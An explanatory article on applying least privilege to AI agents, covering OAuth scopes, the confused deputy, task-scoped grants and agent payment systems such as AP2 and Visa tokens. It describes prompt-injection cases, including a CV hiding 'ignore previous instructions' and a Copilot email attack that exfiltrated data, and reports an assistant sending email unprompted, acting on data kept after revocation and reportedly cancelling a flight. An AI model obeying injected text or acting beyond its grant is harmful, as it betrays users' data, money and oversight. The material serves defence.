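# Matching an AI agent's permissions to its task: the principle of least privilege

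## What permissions an AI agent holds, and the principle of least privilege

An AI agent is a language model that chooses actions towards a goal someone has given it and carries them out with tools. A tool is a function, such as a calendar search or a payment, that the agent can call to read or change something outside itself. What an agent can do therefore depends as much on the accounts, data and money its tools can access as on the model's abilities. Under the principle of least privilege, a person or program should hold only the permissions its current job needs. Computer scientists formulated the principle in the 1970s for computers shared by many users, and administrators have since applied it to employees' accounts, servers and phone apps. It is harder to apply to agents because an agent's job changes with every request.

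### How a request becomes an action

A language model produces text and doesn't run anything itself. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers building on its Claude models, describes tool use as a loop. The developer first gives the model a list of available operations and the format of their inputs. When a user makes a request, the model writes a structured call that names one of these operations and fills in its inputs. Software outside the model runs the call and adds the result to the conversation. The model then either makes another call or answers the user.

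Suppose a woman asks a calendar assistant whether she is free on Thursday afternoon. The model writes a call to search the calendar for Thursday from noon to six. The assistant's software sends the search to the calendar service, which returns two meetings, and the model tells her that she is free from three. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) identifies four separate parties that may take part in such a call: the user who asked, the model that picked the action, the software that holds the credentials and the service that receives the request. In this example, the calendar service receives a request and a credential but not the woman's question, and it accepts or refuses the request on that basis.

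The crudest credential is the user's own password. Hardt (2012), in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, lists the problems with giving it to another company's program. The program has to store the password and gets far more access than it needs, with no time limit. The user can shut out that program only by changing the password, which shuts out all the others too. OAuth, the common web standard that Hardt's document defines, lets a program act on an account at another service without the password. In his example, a woman wants a printing service to print photos she keeps on a photo-sharing site. She logs in at a server that the photo site trusts and approves the request. That server issues the printing service an access token, a string of characters that stands for a specific range of access and lifetime. The printing service presents the token to the photo site, which checks it and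 sends the photos.

A token's access is defined by scopes, which are named sets of operations that the token allows. Each service sets its scopes in advance, without knowing any user's task. Gmail's scopes range from one for seeing and editing labels to one that lets a program read, compose, send and permanently delete all of a user's email. Google tells developers to choose the narrowest scope they can, and to request the widest one only if their program must delete mail immediately, bypassing the trash.

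### Permission, grant, credential and effective authority

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) distinguishes four things that people commonly call "access". The calendar assistant shows why the distinction matters. Suppose its developer planned to add email invitations later, and so asked at sign-up for the widest Gmail scope along with a scope for viewing calendar events. The user granted both by clicking "Allow" once.

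| Term | Meaning | In the calendar assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | An allowed operation on a particular resource | Viewing events on her calendars; deleting mail from her mailbox |
| Grant | A decision that gives an agent one or more permissions | Her click on "Allow", which covered calendar and mail together |
| Credential | What the agent or its tool presents to use a grant | The access token that the server issued after the click |
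| Effective authority | Everything the agent can cause to happen through the credentials and tools within its reach, whether intended or not | Reading her calendar, sending mail in her name, erasing her mail, and entering other accounts whose password-reset links arrive by email |

The last row matters most for safety and is the hardest to fill in. A calendar assistant may be able to reset the password of a shopping account because it has access to the mailbox, even though no one decided it should have that ability. Removing the mail functions from the assistant's list of tools may not remove this authority, because the agent can still reach the mail if another tool can run code and read the token. Parkinson and colleagues make the general point that an issuer of credentials can measure only the authority it has issued, while tokens left behind in tools can let an agent do more.

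### Least privilege and denial by default

Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) gave the classic statement of the principle in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a tutorial paper on guarding stored information against unauthorised use or change. They wrote that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason was to limit damage. A program with few permissions can do little harm through an accident or an error, and when someone does misuse a permission, investigators have fewer programs to examine. They compared the principle to the military rule of "need to know". Their argument applies even when there is no attacker and the program is well written.

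In the same paper, Saltzer and Schroeder proposed a companion principle, fail-safe defaults, for cases where nobody has made a decision. A program starts with no access, and the rules list what it may do rather than what it may not. They defended this by comparing how each kind of list fails. If the calendar assistant's developer forgets to allow calendar viewing, the assistant fails at the first question and someone fixes it that day. If the developer lists prohibitions instead and forgets to include deleting mail, the assistant appears to work, and the mistake may go unnoticed for years.

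In practice, people and programs still hold far more permissions than the principle allows. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's analysis of cloud systems, which found that the accounts of people and programs used only 1% of the permissions they held. They also cite a study of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, which found that 99.8% had more permissions than they needed. People seldom notice excess permissions because most go unused.

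Let T be the set of operations that a task needs, F a grant, and A(F) the set of operations that the grant allows. The grant suffices if it allows every operation the task needs, written T ⊆ A(F). Its excess is A(F) minus T, the operations it allows that the task does not need. The principle of least privilege is to choose a grant that suffices with as little excess as possible.

For the question about Thursday afternoon, T contains only one operation, viewing availability. Google has a calendar scope that permits only this, so a token limited to that scope would leave the excess empty. With the token the assistant actually holds, the excess includes reading the details of every event and performing every mailbox operation. If the woman then asks the assistant to move a meeting, T gains an operation that changes the calendar. An assistant with only the availability scope would then have to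 either fail or obtain a further grant.

Whether a permission is excessive always depends on the task. *SkillScope* (2026), a paper on the add-on "skills" that people install to extend agents, stresses that the same action by the same skill can be legitimate in one task and over-privileged in another. For example, an agent needs to delete mail to clear out a user's old newsletters, but not to tell her what she has on Thursday.

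The notation counts every operation equally, so viewing calendar settings and erasing a mailbox are one element each. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) instead scores an agent's actions from 0 to 1 on six kinds of authority, including changing data, running code, reading secrets and reaching outside the system, and keeps the highest score on each. It then subtracts the level that reviewers judged sufficient for the task and sets any negative result to zero. The result is the excess authority the agent tried to use, including in blocked commands, whereas A(F) minus T measures the excess the agent holds, whether or not it tries to use it.

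### The confused deputy

Unused authority becomes dangerous when someone else can direct the program that holds it. Hardy (1988) named this problem in *The Confused Deputy*, his account of an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics in a file called STAT in a system directory, so Tymshare's staff had given it permission to write to any file in that directory. The same directory held the billing records, in a file called BILL. A customer learned that file's name and gave it as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing information was lost.

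Hardy argued that the compiler ran with authority from two sources, the customer who invoked it and the company that installed it, and that nothing in the system recorded which of them a given write relied on. Checking file names would not have solved the problem, because BILL was not the only sensitive file and some customers might have had good reason to write to that directory. He favoured capabilities, which Saltzer and Schroeder define as unforgeable tickets. A customer would give the compiler a ticket that both identifies the output file and authorises writing to it, so a customer without a ticket for BILL could not make the compiler write to that file.

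In the notation above, T for the compiler's own record-keeping was "write to STAT", and A(F) was "write to anything in the directory". BILL was in the excess, so a tighter licence would have saved it. Hardy points out that STAT needs protection too. A customer could have named that file instead, and a tighter licence would not have helped, because the compiler needed to write to it. Least privilege limits the damage a misled program can do, but the program can still misuse a permission that its job requires.

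### Prompt injection

Anything an agent reads can mislead it. Prompt injections are instructions hidden in content that lead an agent to act for someone other than its user. David C (2025), a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives an example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. A recruiter uses a language model to score CVs, and one candidate's CV contains a hidden instruction to ignore previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. The model processes the recruiter's instruction and the CV as one stretch of text and predicts what comes next, with no built-in boundary to mark the first as a command and the second as material to assess.

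Engineers solved a similar problem in databases, where text typed into a web form could run as a command. They made the database treat commands and data separately. David C thinks a fix of that kind may never exist for language models, and calls them "inherently confusable" deputies. He tells designers to assume that some injections will succeed and to limit the consequences with safeguards outside the model that constrain what the system can do. He says that, in the worst case, an attacker could do whatever direct access to the agent's tools would allow.

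*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that could read a user's email. The attacker sent the user a message containing a hidden prompt. When the user asked Copilot for a summary, the prompt directed it to search for sensitive information, encode what it found and put the result in a harmless-looking link. When the user clicked the link, the data went to the attacker. Copilot only needed permission to read that message to summarise it, but the attack used its wider access to search for other private data.

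Researchers use "confused deputy" for two situations that call for different remedies. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) reserves the term for cases where a user lacks a permission that the agent has, such as when an employee asks a company assistant for everyone's salaries. Checking the employee's own permissions before the assistant acts would stop that. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) uses the term for attacks in which an outsider plants instructions in a web page, email or document that the agent retrieves. The same check would not stop the attack in the Copilot case, because the user was entitled to read her own mail. Surapani and colleagues describe this second situation as untrusted content borrowing the user's authority.

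### Why agents strain the principle

Applying least privilege requires that someone can say what the job is, which is possible for a phone app. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of Android, where the makers of the operating system define a set of permissions, the app's developer selects from it, and the user sees the selection at installation. Because the app does a fixed set of things, an analyst can also read its code and check that it uses each permission. With an agent, there is no app with fixed behavior and no developer to write the policy. The agent has only a task in plain language from a user who may know nothing about security, and the task can change with the next sentence.

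The paper's example is an agent working in a web browser where the user has already logged in to GitLab, a site for managing software projects. The user tells it to comment on issue 745 that the work is done. A least-privilege policy would let the agent open that issue and write in its comment box, but block the rest of GitLab and the rest of the browser session. The user then asks for a summary of issue 745, so the agent no longer needs permission to write. The system could clear the agent's memory and work out a new policy, which is safe but loses what the agent has learned. Or it could adjust the old policy, which is less safe because the agent's working memory now contains text from strangers that could influence the change.

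The usual way round this is to give the agent a standing grant broad enough for any task that may come up. If an agent is to handle tasks T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on under one grant, A(F) must contain all of them, so the excess on any single task includes everything that only the other tasks need. Parkinson and colleagues describe a coding assistant connected to GitHub with a broad token. The token gives the assistant about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository (a project's store of code) that the user can access. Summarising the open issues of one repository needs two read-only tools. In a reported attack that exploited such excess access, a malicious instruction in a public repository steered an agent into reading its user's private repositories and publishing them. A token limited to reading the one repository would have prevented the attack. It would also have blocked the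 user's next task in the example, fixing a failing build, which requires writing code.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls for an agent's access to match its current task and change as the task evolves. Sometimes the task changes because of what the agent reads. Christodorescu and colleagues describe an agent that opens an issue to summarise it, finds that it depends on a second issue, and summarises both, as a user would want. But an attacker could also have left an instruction on the page where the agent learns of the second issue.

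## Why booking one flight does not justify a passport, a bank card and office keys

For some simple tasks, a user can list most of what the agent will need before it starts. Suppose a traveller in Chicago asks an agent to book her a return flight to Denver and gives it everything that might help: a scan of her passport, her bank card details and the login to her work account, which is the agent's equivalent of her office keys. The agent could book the flight with a small fraction of this.

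### What the booking needs from each item

The photo page of a passport shows a traveller's name, date of birth, sex, nationality, place of birth and photograph, and the passport's number and expiry date. Anyone with a copy can try to open accounts in her name at companies that accept a scan as proof of identity. An airline needs much less to sell her a domestic ticket. Under Secure Flight, the US government's programme for checking passengers against watch lists, airlines must collect a passenger's full name, date of birth and sex. For an international flight, they also need her nationality and the passport's number, country of issue and expiry date, which they send to border authorities before departure. Many airlines let passengers add these details after buying the ticket, so an agent booking a flight to Lisbon may be able to finish without them. Neither booking requires her photograph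 or place of birth.

Anyone with the card details can pay any merchant that accepts the card, repeatedly, until the card reaches its limit or the bank cancels it. Booking the flight requires only one payment to one airline, for no more than the traveler is willing to spend. Single-use cards and payment tokens can already impose these kinds of limits.

Office keys open the building at any hour, and a work login opens her email, her calendar and her colleagues' shared files. An agent can book her holiday without any of this access. If she wants to avoid missing a meeting, the agent needs to know only whether she is free on the few dates when she might travel, not what the meetings are about or who will attend.

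The permissions the agent needs also depend on how it books the flight. If it logs in to her frequent-flyer account, it can see her past trips and spend her miles, but it could buy the ticket as a guest without any login. Wei and Xiong (2026), in *Access Control for Agentic AI*, recommend comparing the possible plans before trimming permissions, because permissions can fit one plan exactly and still be excessive if another plan would have needed less.

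### Selective disclosure

The traveller can share only three fields from her passport by typing them into a form. This works if the recipient accepts them without proof, but otherwise she would normally have to show the whole document.

Selective disclosure lets the traveller prove one field of a document without revealing the others. Her digital identity wallet is an app, usually on a phone, that stores documents an authority has signed electronically, such as a driving licence. In one common design, the issuer adds a random value to each field and computes a hash of the result, a short fingerprint that nobody can practically turn back into the original. The issuer then signs the list of hashes. When the traveller needs to prove her date of birth, her wallet sends the signed list, that field and its random value. The recipient recomputes the hash, finds it in the list and checks the signature.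 Without the random values, anyone could discover a hidden date of birth by hashing all of the about 40,000 plausible dates and looking for a match.

Digital identity wallets are still not available everywhere. The US Transportation Security Administration accepts digital driving licences from some states at airport checkpoints, and Apple and Google let Americans create a digital ID from a passport. European Union law gave every member state until the end of 2026 to offer a wallet that supports selective disclosure. Airline booking forms generally still ask for typed details. A wallet would add little to the Denver booking, since the airline accepts what she types and an officer checks her identity at the airport. It would help more with a car rental company that wants proof of a valid licence and currently asks for a scan. However, recipients can still keep any details the wallet shares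 with them.

### Ways to cut a grant

Surapani and colleagues break a tool call down into parts that software can check, including the operation, its target, its arguments, the scope the user delegated and the time. Wei and Xiong propose a formal model in which a grant belongs to one task and lists the consequences it permits, such as "spend up to $50", instead of the tools the agent may call. The grant can also limit the time, total budget, number of uses, device and how many times agents may pass it on. They have not yet measured the model in deployed systems, but each restriction it describes can be applied separately.

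The crudest way to restrict an agent is to remove tools from the list given to the model, but this may leave the underlying access in place, as with the calendar assistant's mail functions. The agent's software can also limit a tool to certain steps of the task, for example by enabling payment only after the traveller has approved a fare.

Limits on arguments matter most for payments, because permission to pay does not by itself restrict whom the agent pays or how much. Suppose a fare-comparison page contains a hidden instruction to buy gift cards. Software outside the model that checks the payee on every call will refuse the payment, whatever the model has read. Wei and Xiong prove more generally that text an agent reads can influence which permitted actions it attempts, but cannot expand its permissions. The proof assumes that every action is checked and that the system has a complete description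 of what each tool can do. They acknowledge that the second assumption is hard to meet for services run by other companies. Hidden text could also steer the agent to a bad $590 flight if the traveller has set a $600 limit.

A tool can also return less data than the service gives it. Google's availability scope for calendars hides event details but doesn't restrict the dates, so the tool has to limit results to one week in March. Software can keep passport details from the model by filling them directly into the airline's form and sending the model only a confirmation that the form is complete. Wei and Xiong recommend a similar arrangement for passwords and keys, in which a separate component holds the secret and makes the approved call, so the secret never reaches the model.

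An expiry time ends access that the user would otherwise forget to revoke. It prevents actions better than it protects information. An agent can't make payments after its permission to pay expires, but it may still have a copy of an inbox it read earlier. Wei and Xiong note that withdrawing permission to read does not bring back information already released.

A limit on uses is harder to enforce when several agents share a job. In one of Wei and Xiong's examples, a task permits one flight, but two helper agents are each allowed one purchase, so together they can buy two. They propose a shared record in which an agent must reserve the purchase before submitting it. The first reservation uses up the allowance, so the second agent's reservation fails. Each purchase also carries an identifying key. If an agent gets no reply and tries again, an airline whose system supports these keys can recognise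 the repeat and avoid selling a second ticket.

If the main agent hands the fare search to a helper agent, the helper needs permission to search but not to pay. Both papers hold that authority should only ever narrow as one agent passes it to another.

The table applies these cuts to the Denver booking, with invented dates and amounts. Every permission expires after two hours, and the main agent can pass on only the permission to search fares.

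| Tool | When the agent can use it | Limits on the call | What the model gets back | Uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check calendar | Before the search | 9 to 13 March | Free or busy | 1 |
| Search fares | Until the traveller approves a fare | Chicago to Denver and back | Flights and prices | 30 |
| Fill in passenger details | After approval | Name, date of birth and sex, on the chosen airline's form | Notice that the form is complete | 1 |
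| Pay | After approval | The chosen airline, up to $600 | Booking reference | 1 |

### The argument from proportion

Limiting the money an agent can reach reduces the expected loss from errors, as a calculation with invented figures shows. Suppose that one booking in 200 (0.5%) goes wrong, and that each bad booking costs the traveller all the money the agent can reach. If the agent holds a card with a $10,000 limit, the expected loss per booking is 0.005 × $10,000, or $50. If it can make only one payment of up to $600, the expected loss is 0.005 × $600, or $3. The fare is $420, so the agent can book the flight equally well either way.

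If p is the share of runs that go wrong, the smaller grant saves p × $9,400 per booking on average. The traveller doesn't need to know p to prefer the smaller grant, because the extra $9,400 of spending power does nothing for this booking and so isn't worth even a small risk of losing the money.

The calculation overstates the saving, because most bad runs would not empty the card. If the agent books the wrong date, the traveller loses about the price of the ticket whether the card is capped or not. Suppose that 0.4% of runs are mistakes like this, costing $420 each, and only 0.1% spend everything the card allows. The expected loss is then $11.68 with the full card and $2.28 with the cap, so the cap saves $9.40 instead of $47. Almost all of that saving comes from the rare runs in which the agent badly overspends or an attacker directs it.

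A cap on each task also doesn't limit total spending. Wei and Xiong point out that an attacker who splits a goal into n tasks, each with a new budget of B, can spend n × B. Ten fraudulent bookings at $600 each would cost the traveller $6,000. Wei and Xiong would add a rolling budget for each person that covers all their tasks.

The best objection to narrow access is that broad access saves the user from granting access again next time. Someone who flies every week would have to set the dates, price cap and passenger details about fifty times a year. If this takes two minutes and she values her time at $30 an hour, each grant costs her $1. Under the first set of figures, that $1 avoids $47 of expected loss, so the grant is worth making. It stops being worth making when p falls below about one in 9,400, which a very reliable agent might achieve. The objection is also stronger for low-risk permissions,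 such as checking her availability, where asking her each time may not be worth the trouble.

She can avoid much of this effort without leaving the access in place. Her software could remember the settings in the table and issue new permissions with the same limits whenever she asks for a flight. She would then only have to confirm the fare, which she would probably want to do anyway. For a different task, such as booking a hotel, she would still have to decide on new limits. Wei and Xiong treat the number of approvals per completed task as a drawback in itself, because people who see too many requests start to approve them without reading.

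### Measuring the excess

Wei and Xiong define two measures of how far a grant exceeds its task. They count effects, such as a payment to a particular payee, but the arithmetic is the same for operations. As before, A(F) is the set of operations the grant allows, and T is the set the task needs. Here, T is the smallest set that any workable plan would need, assuming one exists. U is the set of operations the agent used during the run, and vertical bars mean "the number of operations in".

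The Authority Footprint Ratio is the share of the grant that the agent used:

|U ∩ A(F)| / |A(F)|

The Over-grant Index is the number of granted operations that the task did not need, divided by the number that were granted, needed or both:

|A(F) \ T| / |A(F) ∪ T|

Suppose a booking agent's grant allows 40 operations, the booking needs 5 of them, and the agent uses only those 5. The Authority Footprint Ratio is 5/40, or 0.125, and the Over-grant Index is 35/40, or 0.875. If the grant allowed only the 5 needed operations, the ratio would be 1 and the index 0.

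Each measure can mislead on its own. If the agent needlessly explores the traveller's account and uses 12 operations instead of 5, the ratio rises to 0.3, which looks like a better fit even though the agent has behaved worse. The index stays at 0.875 because it depends on what the booking needed. But a grant that allows only 4 of the 5 needed operations gets the best possible index score, 0, and the booking fails. Wei and Xiong ask researchers to report the measures together with whether the agent completed its task, which would reveal the failure.

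Neither measure accounts for severity. Suppose one of the 35 unneeded operations is paying any merchant up to $10,000, and 30 of the others are harmless, such as viewing seat maps. Removing the 30 harmless operations lowers the index from 0.875 to 0.5, while removing the payment operation lowers it only to 34/39, or about 0.872, even though that eliminates nearly all of the $47 in the first calculation above. Elsewhere in their model, Wei and Xiong rank effects by whether they can be undone. Reading ranks lowest, followed by changes that can be reversed with effort or expense. Payments, disclosures and physical actions that cannot practically be reversed rank highest, and would require new human approval. The index does not use these ranks, so it is better suited to comparing similar grants than to judging how dangerous one is.

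### Booking agents in 2026

Instinct, an invitation-only personal assistant from Spear Street Technology, has access almost as broad as that in the example. According to SC Media's *Instinct AI assistant faces privacy concerns amid praise*, it connects to a user's email, messages and calendars, can access audio, location and screen data, and books travel on request. Instinct's *Privacy Policy* (2026) also lists payment information, such as card details, which the company collects through a payment processor. Testers have praised how well it works. In *I've been using an AI agent for a month*, Bhatia (2026) found it very useful for email, flight tracking and daily tasks but worried about his privacy.

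The best-documented complaints concern email. *Incident 1674* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, records that the investor Katie Jacobs Stanton said Instinct had sent an email from her account without checking with her. The email was innocuous, but she disconnected the assistant from her mail. The company later said it had made changes to prevent some actions. Requiring the user's approval before the assistant sends mail would have prevented this incident. In a second case in the same database, after a user named Vo revoked Instinct's access to Google, Instinct acted on email data it had kept. The entry does not confirm that Instinct could still reach the Gmail account, but it didn't need that access because it already had a copy of the data.

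The evidence about flights is weaker. Direct Message News' *A 23-year-old's AI assistant is now seeking a valuation near Lufthansa's* (2026) reports that Instinct cancelled a user's flight during a query and ran up a $200 no-show fee at a restaurant. If the report is right, withholding permission to cancel bookings would have prevented the cancellation, and requiring approval before each reservation might have prevented the fee.

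Instinct also shows that a booking can need something missing from a list drawn up in advance. Some sites email a one-time code to confirm a purchase, which the table above doesn't cover. *Instinct's AI Assistant Can Book the Table*, a post on the blog of the privacy firm Captain Compliance, points out that an agent able to fetch the code from Gmail can read the rest of the inbox too. The traveller could type in the code herself, or a tool could search for the newest message from the airline and return only the code.

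Airlines can also set limits on agents. On 11 November 2026 United Airlines said it was banning AI agents from booking flights for travellers, citing security risks and possible breaches of federal rules (CBS News, *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers*). Cross (2026), in *AI Booking Agents Banned by United Airlines*, reports that the ban applies to outside agents that United has not authorised, and that it also covers changing and servicing tickets. One of United's reasons is that passengers must make statements at check-in that, in its view, federal rules do not allow them to delegate to an automated system. If United is right, the traveller must make those statements herself, however carefully she limits her agent. Security may not be the only motive, since Cross also reports that United's chief executive, Scott Kirby, does not want a new intermediary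 between the airline and its customers.

The ban covers any agent United has not authorised, however little access the agent has, so it applies to the agent in the table as much as to one with access to the traveller's whole account. Schlappig (2026), in *United Airlines Bans "AI Agents," Claims It's To "Protect Customers"*, warns that the wording is broad enough to include tools that search for seats bookable with miles. United also reserves the right to cancel any reservation made in breach of the rule, so a traveller could lose her seat even if she gave her agent only the permissions in the table.

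## Company spending cards as a model for an agent's limits

Companies have long needed to let employees spend money without giving them access to the company's bank account. Most do this with payment cards that have limits. The employee can spend within the limits but can't change them, because the bank that issued the card checks every payment. Payment companies are now building similar limits for AI agents. The approach works better for money than for email, files and other kinds of access.

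### How a company limits an employee's card

A sales representative's card might allow up to $500 per payment and $2,000 per month, only at airlines, hotels and restaurants, until the end of the year. Visa lets companies set rules on spending, type of merchant, location, business hours and whether the employee pays in person or online. For example, a company can block online payments above a chosen amount or payments outside a list of countries.

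A cap on each payment does not limit the total, so companies add a monthly cap or a limit on the number of payments. Most limits are set slightly above the expected price so that a small added charge doesn't cause a refusal. For example, Highnote's *Spend rules*, a guide for businesses that issue cards, recommends setting an intended $500 limit at $505 or $510 to allow for a cash machine's fee.

Rules on the type of merchant are also loose, because they rely on a four-digit code that the merchant's bank gives each business for its line of trade. The code describes the business, not the purchase, so a card that works only at hotels can pay for drinks at the hotel bar as well as a room.

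The employee submits a receipt for each purchase, and a manager or accountant compares it with what she was supposed to buy. This catches some improper purchases that the limits allow. If she loses the card or leaves, the company cancels it, and everyone else's cards keep working.

### Who enforces the limit

Suppose an employee whose card has a limit of $450 per payment buys a $420 plane ticket online. The airline sends the card number and the amount to its payment processor, which passes them through the card network to the issuer. The issuer checks that the card is active, that the account has enough money or credit, that the payment doesn't look fraudulent and that it meets the company's rules. Sometimes the network checks the rules on the issuer's behalf. The issuer approves or declines the payment within seconds, and the airline issues the ticket only if the payment is approved. The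 money usually moves a day or more later.

If the fare were $460, the issuer would refuse the charge, whatever the employee had told the airline. To get the limit raised, she would have to persuade someone at her company.

An agent's limit needs the same independence, because a prompt injection may lead the model to ignore a limit that exists only in its instructions.

However, when the issuer decides whether to approve a payment, it normally sees only the amount, the time and the merchant's name, category and country. It can tell that $420 is going to an airline, but not whether the ticket is for the right day.

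### Virtual cards

A virtual card is a card number that the issuer links to an existing account without providing a physical card. A company can create one for each purchase, with its own spending cap and expiry date. Some numbers stop working after one payment, so thieves who later steal them from a merchant can't use them. Others work repeatedly but only at one merchant, which suits subscriptions.

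The traveller could use a virtual card with her booking agent today. She would create a card number with a $450 limit, and the agent's software would enter it on the airline's form. The airline would treat it as an ordinary card, so this requires no cooperation from the airline. But anyone who obtains the number before the agent uses it can spend the $450. Some merchants also make a small test charge first, which may use up a number that works only once. The airline and the issuer also get no record of what the traveller asked the agent to buy.

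### Payment systems built for agents

Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets standards for secure logins. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes version 0.2, which is built around mandates, which are digitally signed records of what a user has authorised. A Checkout Mandate covers what the agent may buy and goes to the merchant. A Payment Mandate covers how the agent may pay and goes to the card network, the merchant's payment processor and the company that supplies the card credentials.

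If the user is present at checkout, she approves the final purchase. If not, she approves "open" mandates that list conditions, and the agent later signs "closed" mandates for a specific purchase that meets them. In the documentation's example, a customer authorises one pair of limited-edition gold trainers from a named shop, for up to $200, within the next hour. Nineteen seconds later, the agent submits a purchase at $199.

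The agent drafts the mandates, but the user approves them on a screen. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires that screen to run on ordinary software with no language model involved. A misled agent could still propose bad terms, so the user has to read them. She may sign the mandates with her own key, or the company that provides the agent may sign them after she approves. If the company signs, the merchant relies on its word about what she approved.

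Visa replaces the card number with a token that only one agent can use. Visa's *Intelligent Commerce Developer Guide* (2025) describes a pilot in which the user gives an instruction with a maximum amount, an expiry time and a description of the purchase, then confirms it with a passkey, a login that her device unlocks with a fingerprint, face scan or PIN. Naming a preferred merchant is optional. The guide's sample request has a $10,000 maximum, repeats weekly and leaves the merchant field blank, so an instruction in this format can still be broad. Visa also requires agents to register and checks an agent's digital signature before releasing payment credentials to it.

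OpenAI and Stripe, a payment processor, limit each payment token to a single checkout. Under OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec*, the buyer saves a card in ChatGPT, and OpenAI sends the card details and a set of limits to the merchant's payment processor. The processor returns a token, which OpenAI passes to the merchant. Agentic Commerce Protocol's *Delegate payment*, the reference for the shared standard behind this system, requires every token to specify a maximum amount, currency, merchant, checkout session and expiry time, and allows each token to be used only once. The buyer approves the purchase but doesn't sign anything herself. Stripe's *Process payment credentials from an agent* adds that the agent can revoke a token at any time.

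OpenAI has since made less use of this system. It launched purchases inside ChatGPT in September 2025, but in March 2026 it shifted its shopping features towards helping users find products, as TechInformed's *OpenAI refocuses ChatGPT shopping on discovery* reports. According to Forrester's *Agentic Payments in B2C Commerce*, most merchants with apps in ChatGPT appear to send buyers to their own sites to pay.

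Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* (2026), a draft standard, resembles AP2 but specifies how long each signature should last. The card provider's statement about the user lasts about a year. Her instructions to an agent that will buy in her absence last from one to 30 days, and the agent's signature on a specific purchase lasts about five minutes.

| System | What the user approves | What the merchant receives | Main limits | Who checks them |
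|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP2 | Signed conditions or a signed final purchase | Checkout Mandate and payment token | Items, merchant, amount, card, dates | Merchant checks the items; credential supplier and network check the payment |
| Visa | An instruction, confirmed with a passkey | Card token | Amount, expiry, sometimes merchant | Visa |
| OpenAI and Stripe | The checkout, without a signature | Payment token, card brand and last four digits | Amount, merchant, checkout, expiry, one use | Stripe or another payment processor |
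| Mastercard | Signed conditions or a signed final purchase | Signed checkout details | Amount, payee, merchant | Card network and merchant |

### A $420 fare under a $450 limit

Suppose the traveller wants the agent to book her Denver flight while she is in a meeting, and the airline accepts AP2. She approves open mandates that name the airline, the flight and her card, set a maximum of $450 and expire in two hours. The agent finds the flight at $420. The airline sends the agent a signed checkout with that price, and the agent signs closed mandates for that checkout.

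The agent sends the payment mandates to the company that supplies her card credentials. That company checks that $420 is no more than $450 and that the airline is on her list, then issues a payment token. The agent passes the token and the checkout mandates to the airline, which checks that the flight is the one she named. The airline's payment processor checks that the token belongs to this checkout. The issuer then approves or refuses the payment as it would for any other card purchase. The agent receives receipts for the checkout and the payment.

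If the fare rises to $460, the credential supplier refuses to issue a token. If the airline adds a $25 bag, the total of $445 is within the cap, but the purchase still fails because AP2 doesn't allow items the traveller didn't list. The airline makes this check, although it would profit from selling the bag. If it ignored the mismatch, the signed mandates would be evidence against it in a dispute.

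AP2 has a weaker safeguard against a second purchase. Its rules forbid an agent from submitting the same open mandate again unless the first attempt was rejected. But AP2 also treats the agent as a potential attacker, and an attacker would ignore that rule. The credential supplier should therefore keep its own record of used mandates.

The other systems handle the two amounts differently. With Visa, the traveller's instruction sets a maximum of $450. The agent requests credentials for $420 at this airline, and Visa checks that request against the instruction. When the airline asks for payment, Visa checks the airline's request against the agent's. An attempt to charge $445 should therefore fail the second check, even though it is under her $450 limit.

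With OpenAI and Stripe, the token doesn't include the $450. Stripe tells the agent to set the token's maximum to the transaction total, which is $420. The processor will refuse a charge of $430, but it can't check whether the traveller was willing to pay $420. Either she or the agent's software has to do that.

This arrangement can also keep the seller from learning the spending limit. Stripe lets the seller see the token's maximum, so an airline given a $450 token would see that it could charge $30 more. AP2 puts the $450 in the Payment Mandate, which doesn't go to the merchant unless the merchant processes its own payments. The agent could still reveal the limit while shopping.

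### A cap is not an exact authorisation

A cap limits how much an agent can spend, but it does not ensure that the agent buys what the user requested. Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond OAuth*, point out that if a user tells an agent to pay $100, a $500 limit does not entitle it to pay $499. They distinguish access control, which sets general boundaries for every task, from authorisation, which covers what an agent may do for one task. By this distinction, a company card's monthly limit is access control, while the traveller's approval of a $420 ticket is authorisation. In their system, PAuth, the service that receives a payment request works out from the user's task which payment to expect.

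The Denver flight costs $420, so the $450 cap lets an agent overpay for it by up to $30, or spend the whole $450 on the wrong flight. Lowering the cap to $420 would prevent the overpayment, but the agent could still buy a ticket for the wrong day. The authorisation must identify the flight as well as the price to rule that out.

This is easy if the traveller approves the final checkout, but harder if she leaves before the agent has found a flight. AP2 identifies products by listed codes, so if she would accept any morning flight, the agent would have to list every suitable flight before she signs. When a request doesn't specify an exact product, AP2 lets the merchant require her to return and confirm the purchase, but then she has to interrupt her meeting.

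Many requests also contain conditions that payment software can't easily check. AP2's documentation gives the example of buying two concert tickets close to the main stage for no more than $1,000. Software can check the number of tickets and the price, but "close" is a matter of judgement. One of Visa's examples is a morning flight from Austin to Chicago on 14 September, with a checked bag, for up to $350. The instruction has a separate field for the maximum price but none for the travel date or the bag, so those details would have to go in the written description.

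Mastercard's standard enforces limits on amount, payee and merchant, but treats product name, brand, colour and size as information only. In its example, a user asks for a tennis racket and some balls for under $300 from a named shop. If she does not also restrict the products, an agent that spends $299 on balls passes the checks on price and shop.

### Employees, refunds and disclosed data

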